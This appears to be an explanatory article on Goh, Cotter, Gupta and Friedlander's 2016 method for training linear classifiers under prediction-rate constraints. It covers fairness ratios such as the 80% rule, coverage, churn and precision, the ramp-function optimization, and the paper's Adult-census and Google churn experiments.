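# "Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints" (Goh, Cotter, Gupta and Friedlander, 2016): training classifiers to meet fairness and other goals

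## Writing goals such as fairness and coverage as constraints on prediction rates

A classifier is a model that gives a yes-or-no answer about each example, such as whether to approve a loan application or mail a customer a catalogue. Developers usually train one on examples with known answers, searching for the model that gets the fewest wrong. The resulting classifier may still be unusable because it approves far fewer applicants from one group than from another, or selects more customers than the mailing budget covers. Neither problem necessarily shows up in the error count.

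In *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) proposed handling goals such as fairness and coverage during training. Their method minimizes errors while keeping the classifier's shares of yes and no answers on chosen datasets within limits that the user sets. The goals often concern different datasets. In one example, a developer wants a classifier that is accurate on labelled examples from a biased sample, finds at least 90% of the true positives in a small sample from each of 50 countries, changes few of the current model's decisions on a large unlabelled dataset, and correctly classifies 100 particular examples.

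In 2016, Gabriel Goh was in the mathematics department at the University of California, Davis, Andrew Cotter and Maya Gupta worked at Google, and Michael Friedlander was at the University of British Columbia. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Gabriel Goh* lists Friedlander as Goh's doctoral adviser. They presented the paper at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in Barcelona. Goh later became known for his work at OpenAI on interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. The later papers on the method came from Cotter and Gupta's group, without Goh. One of these, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), replaced the name "dataset constraints" with the more precise "rate constraints".

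### Prediction rates

The 2016 method trains linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With x for the features, w for the weights and b for the threshold, it answers yes when ⟨w, x⟩ − b is positive. The positive prediction rate on a dataset D is the share of its examples that receive a yes:

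pos(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[⟨w, x⟩ − b > 0], summed over every x in D

Here |D| is the number of examples, and the bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The negative prediction rate, neg(D), is 1 − pos(D). Goh and colleagues write the two rates as s_p and s_n.

The formula makes no use of labels. They come in through the choice of dataset: a user with labelled data splits it into D⁺, the truly positive examples, and D⁻, the truly negative ones, and measures a rate on each part. The classifier's mistakes are then the no answers on D⁺ and the yes answers on D⁻, so the error rate is

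(|D⁺| × neg(D⁺) + |D⁻| × pos(D⁻)) / |D|

Most of the goals in the paper come from the same move, with a different way of cutting up the data.

### Coverage and recall

Coverage is the positive prediction rate on a whole dataset. A company with the budget to send a printed catalogue to 10% of its customers can require pos(D) ≤ 0.10. Checking this constraint needs no labels, which is useful because labels cost money and unlabelled examples are usually plentiful. A developer can therefore train on whatever labelled sample is available, even a skewed one, and impose the coverage limit on a large unlabelled sample that represents the customers the company will face.

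Cotter and colleagues add two further uses for coverage constraints. The first is to build prior knowledge into training. A model that classifies Americans by sex should label about 51% of them women, and a developer can set separate figures for individual states. The second is to compare models fairly. Suppose model A answers yes on 40% of the test examples and model B on only 35%, and B looks more accurate. If false alarms are worse than misses, this comparison doesn't show which model is better. Training B to the same coverage as A makes the two comparable, without the team having to agree on how serious each kind of mistake is.

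Recall is the share of truly positive examples that the classifier labels positive, so a minimum recall of κ is written pos(D⁺) ≥ κ. Cotter and colleagues imagine a classifier that awards free school lunches, trained for overall accuracy but required to reach 95% recall on the neediest students. The dataset in that constraint contains only those students, so the constraint does not directly restrict predictions for anyone else.

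### Fairness between groups

Fairness goals can be written as constraints on prediction rates by splitting the data by group. If A and B are the examples from two groups, demographic parity requires both groups to receive positive predictions at the same rate, pos(A) = pos(B), regardless of their true labels. Equal opportunity requires the same recall in both groups, pos(A⁺) = pos(B⁺), where A⁺ and B⁺ are the truly positive members of each. Equalized odds is stricter and also requires equal false positive rates, pos(A⁻) = pos(B⁻).

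Goh and colleagues took these three definitions from Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who satisfied them by training an ordinary classifier and then choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. Zafar and colleagues had added a constraint to training, but it applied to the covariance between predictions and group membership rather than to the prediction rates, which the 2016 paper constrains directly.

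Exact equality is seldom necessary, and a ratio can take its place. The best-known ratio comes from US employment guidelines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If A is the group with the higher rate, the 80% rule is

pos(B) ≥ 0.8 × pos(A)

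The paper's framework accepts only upper limits on sums with non-negative weights, so this needs rearranging. Since pos(B) equals 1 − neg(B), the same condition is

0.8 × pos(A) + neg(B) ≤ 1

Suppose a lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The left side is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.10, which is above 1, so the classifier fails. If it approves 40% of group B instead, the left side is 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00, and it just passes. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give a case with approval rates of 90% and 67%, a ratio of 74%. The left side is then 0.72 + 0.33 = 1.05, which also fails.

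This inequality only prevents B's rate from falling too far below A's. The regulation compares each group's rate with that of the group with the highest rate, so a developer who does not know in advance which group that will be needs a second constraint with A and B swapped.

Passing the test also does not establish compliance with the law, because the regulation treats the ratio as evidence. Raghavan and Kim observe that many efforts to build fair models nevertheless cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of compliance. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is moving to rescind the guidelines, with a projected effective date of January 2027 according to the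 National Law Review, which adds that other agencies could continue to apply them. These changes do not affect the mathematics, since the user can replace 0.8 with any ratio κ.

### Churn and egregious examples

Churn is the share of examples on which a new classifier's decision differs from that of the deployed one. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the examples that the deployed model labels positive and negative. A decision flips when the new classifier answers yes on H⁻ or no on H⁺, so a churn limit of κ is

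|H⁻| × pos(H⁻) + |H⁺| × neg(H⁺) ≤ κ × |D|

This version comes from Cotter and colleagues. The expression in the 2016 paper repeats two terms where two others belong, apparently because of a misprint. Churn, like coverage, can be measured without labels. It requires only the old model's decisions.

Goh and colleagues explain that limiting churn makes it cheaper to check whether each new version of a model is better than the last. If a team compares every candidate on the same test set, its models gradually fit that set, and the test stops being independent. It is safer to draw a fresh sample for each comparison and pay for labels only where the two models disagree. The labeling cost then depends on how often they disagree.

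A deployed model might be 70% accurate and a candidate to replace it 75% accurate. The number of labels needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that the candidate is better depends on how often the two models differ. In the best case, they differ on 5% of examples and the candidate is right every time, so a dozen or so labels are enough. In the worst case, the old model alone is right on 25% of examples and the candidate alone on 30%, so they differ on 55%. The candidate is then right in only 30 of every 55 disagreements, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and the team needs closer to 1,000 labels.

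High churn can also disrupt other systems that depend on the classifier, and confuse its users. But a tight limit on churn also limits improvement, since a model cannot gain five points of accuracy while changing fewer than 5% of its decisions. Cotter and colleagues therefore suggest a variant, loss-only churn, which counts a flipped decision only if the old one was right, though this requires labels. They also suggest different limits for different slices of the data. For example, a worldwide product might have a tight limit in a country where checking changes is expensive and a loose one elsewhere.

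Egregious examples are ones that would be especially embarrassing to get wrong. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the sets of positive and negative egregious examples, the constraints are pos(E⁺) ≥ κ and neg(E⁻) ≥ κ, where κ is the minimum share of each set that the classifier must get right. (The 2016 paper prints the second inequality reversed, which contradicts its own description.) Cotter and colleagues compare such a set to an "integrated unit test". Unit tests are small automatic checks that programmers run on their code to detect failures, but training with these constraints can also correct them.

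### The general problem, and the case of precision

All of these goals fit one optimization problem. With k datasets D₁ to Dₖ and m constraints, the user chooses non-negative weights α and β and limits γ, and the algorithm looks for the w and b that

minimize Σᵢ [αᵢ₀ pos(Dᵢ) + βᵢ₀ neg(Dᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to Σᵢ [αᵢⱼ pos(Dᵢ) + βᵢⱼ neg(Dᵢ)] ≤ γⱼ for each j from 1 to m

The objective is usually the number of errors plus a term that discourages large feature weights. Each constraint sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of prediction rates, with non-negative weights. These requirements exclude nothing, because a positive prediction rate equals one minus the negative prediction rate, a substitution used for the 80% rule. The rates jump as examples cross the decision boundary, so the problem cannot be optimized directly. The paper replaces these counts with a smoother ramp function and uses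 a classifier that sometimes answers at random.

That replacement matters for precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Precision is a ratio with a moving denominator: changing the classifier changes both how many yes answers are right and how many there are. Recall avoids the problem, because the number of truly positive examples stays fixed. To require precision of at least 90%, the user multiplies through by the denominator. True positives must be at least 0.9 times the sum of true and false positives, and after the usual exchange of rates this becomes

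0.1 × |D⁺| × neg(D⁺) + 0.9 × |D⁻| × pos(D⁻) ≤ 0.1 × |D⁺|

With 100 positive examples, the right side is 10. If a classifier finds 80 of them and raises 10 false alarms, the left side is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The classifier fails the constraint, as it should, because its precision is 80/90, or 89%. With 8 false alarms, the left side is 9.2 and the classifier passes, with a precision of 91%.

For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same example, the rearranged constraint is equivalent to the original. A randomized classifier meets it only on average, and its average precision can differ from the precision calculated from its average counts. In an extreme case, chance might produce either 95 correct yes answers and 5 false alarms or 5 correct and 5 false, with equal probability. The average counts are 50 and 5, which gives a ratio of 91% and satisfies the constraint, but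 the average precision is 72.5%. When the classifier draws its answer for each example separately, as in the 2016 method, and makes many positive predictions, the counts vary much less and the gap should be small. Still, Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the randomized version limits only a "precision-like quantity". Cotter and colleagues add that the size of a small violation of the rearranged constraint does not translate directly into an amount of precision. The same difficulty affects other ratios, such as the number of cases a new model wins against an old one divided by the number it loses.

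### Why a constraint and not a penalty

A more familiar way to pursue several goals is to add a weighted penalty for each one to the training objective. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked how the user should choose these weights. Under the constrained formulation, the user chooses limits instead. The algorithm still uses weights, in the form of Lagrange multipliers, but training adjusts them until the constraints hold.

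Goh and colleagues prefer constraints to penalty weights because a constraint keeps its meaning when other goals are added. A requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing whether it stands alone or beside a hundred requirements for other places. The effect of a penalty weight of 3 on Indian recall, however, depends on all the other weights, and these may interact in unexpected ways when the goals concern different datasets. A constraint is also easy to check afterwards by measuring whether recall in India reached 80%.

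Teams usually give extra weight in training to egregious examples, the ones that are especially bad to misclassify, but the right weight is hard to set. Too much weight distorts how the classifier treats similar examples, and too little leaves the mistake uncorrected. Even a well-chosen weight needs adjusting as the team adds data and features.

This argument seems right about meaning, but it does not extend to errors. Adding other requirements does not change what the recall requirement for India means, but it may greatly change how many errors the classifier must accept to satisfy it. Setting a hard limit of 0.80 on a fairness ratio also means treating 0.79 as unacceptable, however many errors it would prevent, and 0.81 as no better than 0.80. That suits a mailing budget or a legal threshold better than a vaguer wish for low churn, for which a developer will probably want to train at several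 limits and compare the results.

### How a choice of constraints goes wrong

The formulation allows limits that cannot all be met. Suppose 20% of customers would respond to a catalogue, the budget covers mailing it to 10%, and the developer also asks for 80% recall. Even a perfect classifier could reach only half of the responders, so no solution exists. Conflicts are harder to spot when they depend on what a linear classifier can separate. A handful of egregious examples may make the constraints impossible to satisfy if they closely resemble ordinary examples with the opposite label, so Goh and colleagues advise "extreme care" with such constraints. For equality constraints, Cotter and colleagues suggest leaving a margin between the upper and lower limits, which makes the optimization easier.

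Sometimes only a useless classifier can satisfy a set of constraints. Rejecting everyone gives both groups a positive rate of zero, which satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. It also passes the 80% rule, since zero is at least 80% of zero. Training to minimize errors ordinarily avoids such classifiers. But Cotter and colleagues warn that when some groups are much easier to classify than others, a degenerate classifier may be the only way to equalize a measure across groups. A classifier can also equalize accuracy by doing worse on the easy group without doing any better on the hard one. They propose instead requiring a minimum accuracy for every group, which any group may exceed.

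The developer also has to choose between definitions of fairness, which can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. A perfect classifier approves exactly the qualified applicants. It satisfies equal opportunity, because recall is 100% in both groups, but it fails the 80% rule. That rule requires 0.8 times A's approval rate plus B's rejection rate to be at most 1, and here the sum is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.20. To pass, the developer could approve 20 unqualified members of B, turn down 25 qualified members of A, or combine the two. The optimization will find the option with the fewest errors, but it can't show whether the 80% rule was the right constraint to choose.

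The answer may depend on where the labels came from. If "qualified" records the judgement of past loan officers who underrated group B, then B may have had 40 good applicants rather than 20. An equal-opportunity constraint would not help the 20 who were wrongly labeled unqualified, because they are outside B⁺. Cotter and colleagues therefore find label-based goals less compelling when the training data isn't fully trusted. Demographic parity avoids this problem by ignoring the labels, but it also ignores any real differences between the groups. Cotter and colleagues call fairness "a complex moral and policy problem" and note that some suitable formulations may not concern groups at all, and limits on group rates would not capture those.

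## Training a classifier under the constraints

Most training algorithms change a model's weights a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the objective. That doesn't work when the objective and the constraints count predictions. An example's score is ⟨w, x⟩ − b, and its sign determines the prediction. If a small change in the weights raises an applicant's score from −0.2 to −0.1, the prediction is still no and the prediction rate doesn't change. The rate's slope is zero except where a score crosses zero, so the algorithm has no direction to follow.

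### The ramp function

Goh and colleagues replace each count with a ramp function of the score z:

σ(z) = max(0, min(1, 1/2 + z))

The ramp is 0 for scores below −1/2, 1 for scores above 1/2, and a straight line in between. An applicant with a score of −0.2 now adds 0.3 to the count of positive predictions, and one with a score of −0.1 adds 0.4, so small changes in score affect the count. The ramp rate, which is the average of these values over a dataset, replaces pos(D) in the objective and in every constraint.

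This substitution can be read in two ways. In the first, the ramp approximates a fixed classifier, which predicts positive whenever the score is positive. In the second, the classifier is randomized and predicts positive with probability σ(z), so its expected positive prediction rate is exactly the ramp rate. One conference reviewer of the paper could not tell whether the randomization affected training or only the final predictions. An appendix explains that training is identical under both readings and only the rule for classifying new examples differs. Logistic regression similarly treats its outputs as probabilities during training, and its users often apply a fixed cut-off afterwards.

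The ramp rate can be a poor approximation of a fixed classifier's true rate. If every example scores 0.1, the ramp rate is 60%, but the classifier labels every example positive, so the true rate is 100%. The gap shrinks as scores move away from the boundary. If each example's ramp value is within 0.05 of its true count, 0 or 1, then each group's ramp rate is within 0.05 of its true rate, and the difference between two groups' rates is off by at most 0.10.

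Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) tested a way to close the gap in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. They rounded the corners of the same ramp and trained models under limits on the ratio between two groups' positive rates, as in the 80% rule. The fixed classifiers came close to the requested ratios but fell short. The researchers then multiplied every score by 50 before applying the function, which narrowed the sloping part from a width of 1 to 0.02, and the achieved ratios closely matched the requested ones. In the 2016 formulation, making w and b 50 times larger would have the same effect, but it would also increase the term (λ/2)‖w‖² 2,500-fold. How well the ramp describes a fixed classifier therefore depends partly on λ, which is unrelated to the user's goals.

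### Why not the hinge alone?

Another reviewer asked why the paper did not simply use the hinge function, max(0, 1/2 + z), which equals the ramp for scores up to 1/2 and then keeps rising. The hinge is convex, so it curves only upwards. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so a single round of training would be enough.

The difficulty is that a hinge average is not a rate. Take four examples with scores of −1, −0.2, 0.3 and 2:

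| Score | −1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.90 |

If the user limits coverage to 55%, this classifier passes under either reading of the ramp, but a solver using the hinge would reject it. Nearly all of the excess comes from the last example. If its score rose to 10, the hinge average would be 2.9, or 290% of the dataset, although no decision would change. Goh and colleagues note that the hinge cannot distinguish one very bad example from ten slightly bad ones.

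This is a good argument, but the paper did not test it, as neither of its experiments includes a classifier trained with hinge constraints. The reviewer also asked for a comparison with Thorsten Joachims's 2005 method, which used hinge approximations for some of the same goals. The published paper cites the method but does not run it. It does report that Gasso and colleagues, who used the ramp in 2011 to limit false positives, got results similar to or slightly better than a hinge method's.

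Later experiments mostly favour bounded functions. Cotter and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict which customers would sign up for a bank's product. They limited how far the positive rate for each of five age groups could exceed the overall rate. With hinge constraints, the final model predicted the more common answer for every customer. Its test error was 11.4%, against 9.4% without constraints. However, the best model from earlier in the same run met the limits with an error of 9.6%, so hinge constraints could work in this experiment, but not reliably.

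Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, compared several stand-ins, using them as penalties instead of constraints. On Adult, a set of US census records often used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the hinge left a gap of 5.1 percentage points between men's and women's positive rates. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, left a gap of 3.3 points, and a steeper sigmoid left 2.9. Accuracy was about 80% in all three cases. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the three functions left similar gaps between racial groups, at 3.3, 3.4 and 3.0 points respectively. The researchers attribute the hinge's weakness to examples far from the boundary, which fits the arithmetic above.

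Yao and colleagues list the ramp among the functions that do not guarantee fairness, though they did not test it. They are correct for a fixed classifier, but satisfying the ramp constraint does guarantee the expected rates of a randomized classifier on the training data.

### Majorization-minimization

The ramp's flat top makes the problem non-convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Goh and colleagues use majorization-minimization, which replaces a difficult function with an easier one that never falls below it and equals it at the current solution. The algorithm minimizes the easier function, builds a new one at the result and repeats.

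The algorithm needs only two convex upper bounds on the ramp. The hinge equals the ramp for scores up to 1/2, and the constant 1 equals it for scores of 1/2 or more. For each example, the algorithm uses whichever bound equals the ramp at the example's current score. For rates of negative predictions, it uses the mirror images of these bounds.

With the four scores above, the first three examples get the hinge and the fourth gets the constant. The bound on the positive rate is (0 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 1)/4 = 0.525, the same as the ramp rate. Now suppose that solving the convex problem moves the scores to −1, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The ramp rate falls to (0 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4 = 0.35. The bound still counts the fourth example as 1, so it stands at 0.425. The solver kept 0.425 under the user's limit, so the ramp rate is under it too, with room to spare. In the next round the fourth example has a score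 below 1/2 and gets the hinge, which brings the bound down to 0.35 and makes that room available. (A fixed classifier would still say yes to half of the examples, because two scores remain positive.)

The same reasoning shows that no round can break a constraint that held at the start. The current solution satisfies the new convex problem, because the bounds equal the ramp rates there, so that problem always has a solution. Whatever the solver returns keeps the bounds within the limits, and the ramp rates are no higher than the bounds. The objective can't get worse either:

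ramp objective (new) ≤ bound (new) ≤ bound (old) = ramp objective (old)

The middle step holds because the solver minimizes the bound over a set that includes the old solution. If it does so only approximately, the objective may rise by up to the solver's tolerance.

The algorithm does not necessarily find the best classifier available, because its bounds are exact at the current solution but can be far too high elsewhere. An example that scores 0.3 now has the hinge as its bound, so if another solution raised its score to 5, it would count as 5.5 positive predictions instead of 1. A much better classifier may therefore appear to break a constraint that it satisfies. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm ends at a suboptimal solution that depends on where it began.

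A reviewer of Goh and colleagues objected to the flat bound. If an example's score is above 1/2 at the start of a round, its bound stays at 1 for that round whatever happens to the score, and the reviewer thought this made the scheme "sound like a bad idea". With the hinge, lowering the score would still lower the bound. In the example, the fourth score fell from 2 to 0.2 only because all examples share the same feature weights, which changed for other reasons. If it had stayed above 1/2, this constraint would not have pushed it down in the next round either.

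The algorithm can get stuck partly because the ramp, like the true rate, is flat at high scores. Lowering a score from 2 to 1 changes no decision, so a measure of the rate should ignore the difference. But the flatness also leaves the algorithm with no indication of which way to adjust the classifier, which might need to bring several high scores below zero to reach a better solution. The paper proves that each round is safe but doesn't show how often the algorithm gets stuck in this way.

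### Where to start

All of these guarantees assume a starting point that satisfies every constraint. In their fairness experiment, Goh and colleagues started with all weights at zero. Every example then has a score of 0 and a 1/2 probability of a yes, so both groups have the same rate and demographic parity holds. The 80% rule also holds, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9, below the limit of 1.

Starting from zero also gives a better answer to the question about the hinge than the paper does. At a score of 0, every example gets the hinge as its bound, for both positive and negative rates, so none begins on a flat bound. The first round therefore solves exactly the hinge problem that the reviewer proposed, and a user who stops there has the hinge classifier. The ramp method's extra rounds can only improve on that solution, as measured by the ramp objective.

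The all-zero start fails when the user requires 90% recall, because it finds only half of the positive examples. Changing the threshold to b = −1/2 gives every example a probability of 1, which meets the recall requirement but breaks any limit on coverage. Any start that treats all examples alike has recall equal to its coverage, so it cannot combine 90% recall with 10% coverage, even if positives are rare enough for a good classifier to achieve both.

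The algorithm assumes a starting model that already satisfies the constraints. If the constraints limit churn and forbid any loss of recall, the deployed model is a natural candidate, provided that it is linear in the same features and few of its scores are near zero. Otherwise, a developer could first run the algorithm to minimize the shortfall in recall, then constrain the shortfall once it is small enough. That first run could get stuck before then, but this would not prove that the constraints conflict.

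### Solving each round

Each round leaves a convex problem with constraints. Goh and colleagues give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier and add to the objective the multiplier times the amount by which the bounded rates exceed the limit. This amount is negative when the rates are below the limit. With the multipliers fixed, the problem is to minimize a weighted sum of hinge functions plus (λ/2)‖w‖². This is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps its hinge penalties and feature weights small, and standard software can solve it.

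Under the 80% rule, for instance, 0.8 × pos(A) + neg(B) must be at most 1. If the multiplier is v, each member of A has a penalty weight of 0.8v/|A| for a positive prediction, and each member of B has a penalty weight of v/|B| for a negative one. The errors add their own weights, so a truly positive member of A can have one penalty that pushes the score up and another that pushes it down. Examples whose bound is flat drop out of the sum.

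The algorithm chooses the multipliers v that maximize F(v), the lowest achievable penalized objective. In a convex problem, this maximum normally equals the best objective achievable under the constraints. The algorithm searches for it using cutting planes. In an invented example with one constraint, the support vector machine at v = 0 returns a classifier that has an objective of 0.20 and exceeds the limit by 0.10. For any other v, the same classifier has a penalized objective of 0.20 + 0.10v. The best classifier for that v can't have a higher one, so this line is an upper bound on F, called a cut.

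Suppose a second run, at v = 3, returns a classifier with an objective of 0.30 before the constraint term is added, and 0.05 of slack under the limit. Its line is 0.30 − 0.05v. The two lines cross at v = 2/3, at a height of about 0.267, so F cannot exceed 0.267. The first run already showed that F reaches 0.20 at v = 0. The algorithm tries another value of v, adds another line, and stops when the upper bound is close enough to the best value found. Early runs can be approximate, and therefore quick, because even a poor classifier gives a valid upper bound, though a higher one. With several constraints the lines become planes, and the search has one dimension per constraint, however many features the classifier has.

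This outer search is needed to find a multiplier for each rate constraint, because support vector machine software takes those multipliers as fixed weights and cannot supply them. A reviewer questioned the need for the search, since most such software already returns dual variables, another name for multipliers. Those dual variables are for the hinge penalties on individual examples.

### What it costs

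The algorithm also needs a rule for choosing the next set of multipliers. The simple rule, which the paper's churn experiment used, picks the highest point of the ceiling, or v = 2/3 in the example. Goh and colleagues have no proof of how fast it converges. Their proof covers a different rule, which picks the centre of mass of the region between the ceiling and the best value found so far. A cut at that point always removes at least 18% of the region's volume, so the region shrinks quickly. Their bound on the number of arithmetic operations in one round is

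Õ(dnm + dm²k²/ε)

Here d is the number of features, n the total number of examples, m the number of constraints, k the number of datasets and ε the tolerance. Õ means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term is roughly m passes over the data. The second term grows as the user asks for a more precise solution, and increasing the number of constraints from 1 to 10 multiplies it by 100.

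Goh and colleagues call their reliance on the centre of mass "unrealistic". The centre of mass of a many-sided region is hard to compute in more than a few dimensions, and the formula doesn't include that work. It is easy to compute in one dimension, so they recommend the rule for a similar search over the threshold b.

The formula also omits the factor 1/λ from its second term. In the churn experiment λ was 10⁻⁷, so the missing factor is ten million. Worst-case bounds can far exceed actual running times, and this one gives little idea of them, especially since it applies to a rule for choosing multipliers that the experiments did not use. It also covers only one round of majorization-minimization. The churn experiment used five, and the paper doesn't report whether more would have helped.

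One of the paper's reviewers suggested the simpler approach of solving the convex problem directly with a standard quadratic programming solver, which is possible because the problem consists of straight-line pieces and a quadratic term. The solver would return the multipliers along with the classifier, without an outer search or a centre-of-mass calculation. Goh and colleagues say they chose their design because existing support vector machine software makes it easy to implement efficiently. This is plausible for the churn experiment, where a quadratic program would need extra variables for about 200,000 training examples on top of some 30,000 feature weights. The fairness experiment had only about 33,000 examples and 123 features, so a standard solver would probably have worked. The paper does not compare the two approaches.

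Reviewers also asked for timings, and for the complexity analysis to appear in the main text. The published version has no timings and leaves the analysis in an appendix, but it does clarify a remark about speed. One reviewer thought the paper claimed that the ramp loss was faster than the hinge loss, which made no sense for a method that solves a series of hinge-loss problems. The tenfold speedup belonged to Gasso and colleagues' algorithm, and the published version says that the new method does not share it.

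Another complaint was that the method trains only linear classifiers. An appendix extends it to kernels, functions that compare pairs of examples and allow curved decision boundaries, but each step then takes up to n kernel evaluations instead of d simple operations. The method does not extend to neural networks. Cotter and colleagues, who wanted to train those too, later described the 2016 solver as "a bit slow" and hard to use with more than a handful of constraints, and replaced it with stochastic gradients.

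## Checking that the constraints hold and what they cost

Goh and colleagues ran two experiments with the method, one on fairness and one on churn. In each, they compared constrained training with a simpler way of building the classifier and tested both on examples not used in training.

### Income predictions for men and women

The fairness experiment used the Adult census records, which date from 1994, to predict incomes above $50,000 from 123 features covering education, race, sex, relationship status and so on. Goh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 32,561 people, tested them on 16,281, and limited the ratio between men's and women's positive prediction rates:

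pos(M) ≤ pos(F)/κ

M and F are the men and women in the training data. Setting κ to 0.8 gives the 80% rule, and setting it to 1 stops the men's rate from exceeding the women's. The researchers tried a range of values, averaged each result over 100 runs, and plotted test error against the ratio each classifier achieved on the test set.

For comparison, they trained a support vector machine under a constraint from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*. It limits the covariance between sex and the classifier's scores:

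−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × scoreᵢ ≤ c

N is the number of examples, zᵢ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and z̄ is the share of men. The middle expression equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the gap between men's and women's average scores, and Goh and colleagues limited that gap directly. This constraint is attractive because average scores are linear in the feature weights, so a convex training problem stays convex.

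However, an average score is a poor guide to how many scores are positive. Suppose five men score 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and five women score −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4. Both groups average zero, so the constraint holds exactly, yet the classifier labels 80% of the men and 20% of the women positive. Conversely, if two men score 3 and −1 and two women score 1 and −1, the rates are equal but the averages are 1 and 0. Zafar and colleagues write that equal rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large enough training set, but copying these four people a thousand times would not change the gap between the averages.

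*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint from the rates themselves. If all scores lie between −R and R, the men's positive rate exceeds the women's by at most 1 + gap/R, where the gap is the men's average score minus the women's. Even when the gap is zero, this bound is 1, the largest difference possible between two rates. The constraint also omits the decision threshold, although moving the threshold changes both rates. In *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk cite an analysis by Lohaus and colleagues and likewise describe linear stand-ins of this kind as too loose to produce fair models.

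The ramp method had a lower test error than this baseline at every level of fairness, and it reached ratios that the baseline could not reach with any value of c. It was also easier to control, because κ predicted the test ratio fairly well, while c has no clear meaning. The 2016 paper calls the new method "much more accurate", but Cotter and colleagues later put the gain at up to 0.5%, or about 80 of the 16,281 people in the test set.

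A stronger baseline would have been an ordinary classifier with a separate threshold for each sex, the approach of Hardt, Price and Srebro. Goh and colleagues cite this approach but did not test it, although they say that shifting the threshold after training can coarsely handle some simple problems, particularly those with a single constraint. This problem had only one. Sex was also among the features, and its weight in a linear classifier adds a fixed amount to every man's score relative to every woman's, which has the same effect as separate thresholds. The constrained classifier may have met its limit largely in this way, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the rest of the training contributed. Later researchers compared the two approaches on a far larger scale.

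The paper leaves out Joachims's method and tests fairness on only one dataset and one attribute. Its experiments use one constraint for fairness and two for churn, far fewer than its 50-country example would require.

### Why parity costs accuracy on these data

About 31% of the men in the Adult training data have positive labels, meaning they earned more than $50,000, which is nearly three times the rate for women (11%). The data also include about twice as many men, so nearly six times as many men as women have positive labels.

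A classifier that predicted every label correctly would have these same rates and fail the 80% rule. Meeting the rule with the fewest errors would require raising the women's rate to 24.5% by giving positive predictions to about 1,450 women whose labels are negative. Those errors amount to 4.5% of the training set, compared with 6.5% for exact parity. A real classifier can lose less accuracy than this, because it already makes many mistakes near the decision boundary and changing its predictions there may add few errors.

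This loss of measured accuracy matters less when the labels are biased. Zafar and colleagues think parity can be "a rather misleading notion of fairness" when the labels reliably show which decisions were right. The Adult labels fit neither case neatly, because they may record incomes correctly, but those incomes could reflect discrimination in pay.

### The churn experiment

The second experiment came from a Google product. The classifier decided whether to show a user a particular interface element, based on 31 features that a fixed function expanded into about 30,000. Google already had a model in use, and the researchers wanted a more accurate one that found at least as many true positives and changed few of its decisions.

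They had three datasets, and used 80% of each for training:

| Dataset | Examples | Labels | Sampling | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 131,840 | By hand | Active: chosen as useful to label | Minimize errors |
| D₂ | 53,877 | By hand | Random | Minimize false positives; keep recall at or above the deployed model's |
| D₃ | 68,892 | None | Random | Keep churn below a target |

Different goals might need separate datasets. For example, D₁ is the largest labelled set, but its sampling makes it poorly suited to estimating how often the product's decisions would change. D₃ is better for that because it is a random sample.

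The baseline was an unconstrained support vector machine trained on D₁ and D₂, whose threshold the researchers shifted to reach the required recall. They chose the regularization parameter λ that worked best for this baseline and used it for both methods, which if anything favoured the baseline. On average over 10 runs, the constrained classifier with a fixed threshold had lower churn and lower error at every churn target, and it met the recall requirement.

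The result supports the claim that limiting churn need not reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence for this method, because the baseline did not try to reduce churn. The paper mentions another approach to churn, by Fard and colleagues, but does not compare the two. Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment because its data and code are proprietary, whereas the fairness experiment used public data and the researchers released its code. A reviewer of the paper thought the experiments supported the general idea of training with such constraints but did "not justify the algorithmic decisions".

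### Fixed or randomized predictions

The randomized classifier's churn matched the targets almost exactly on the training data, as the theory predicts, but exceeded them on the test data. Goh and colleagues suspected overfitting, since the classifier had 30,000 weights and the training part of D₃ had only about 55,000 examples. The fixed version's churn mostly stayed well below the targets, except at the lowest one, and that version was clearly the better of the two.

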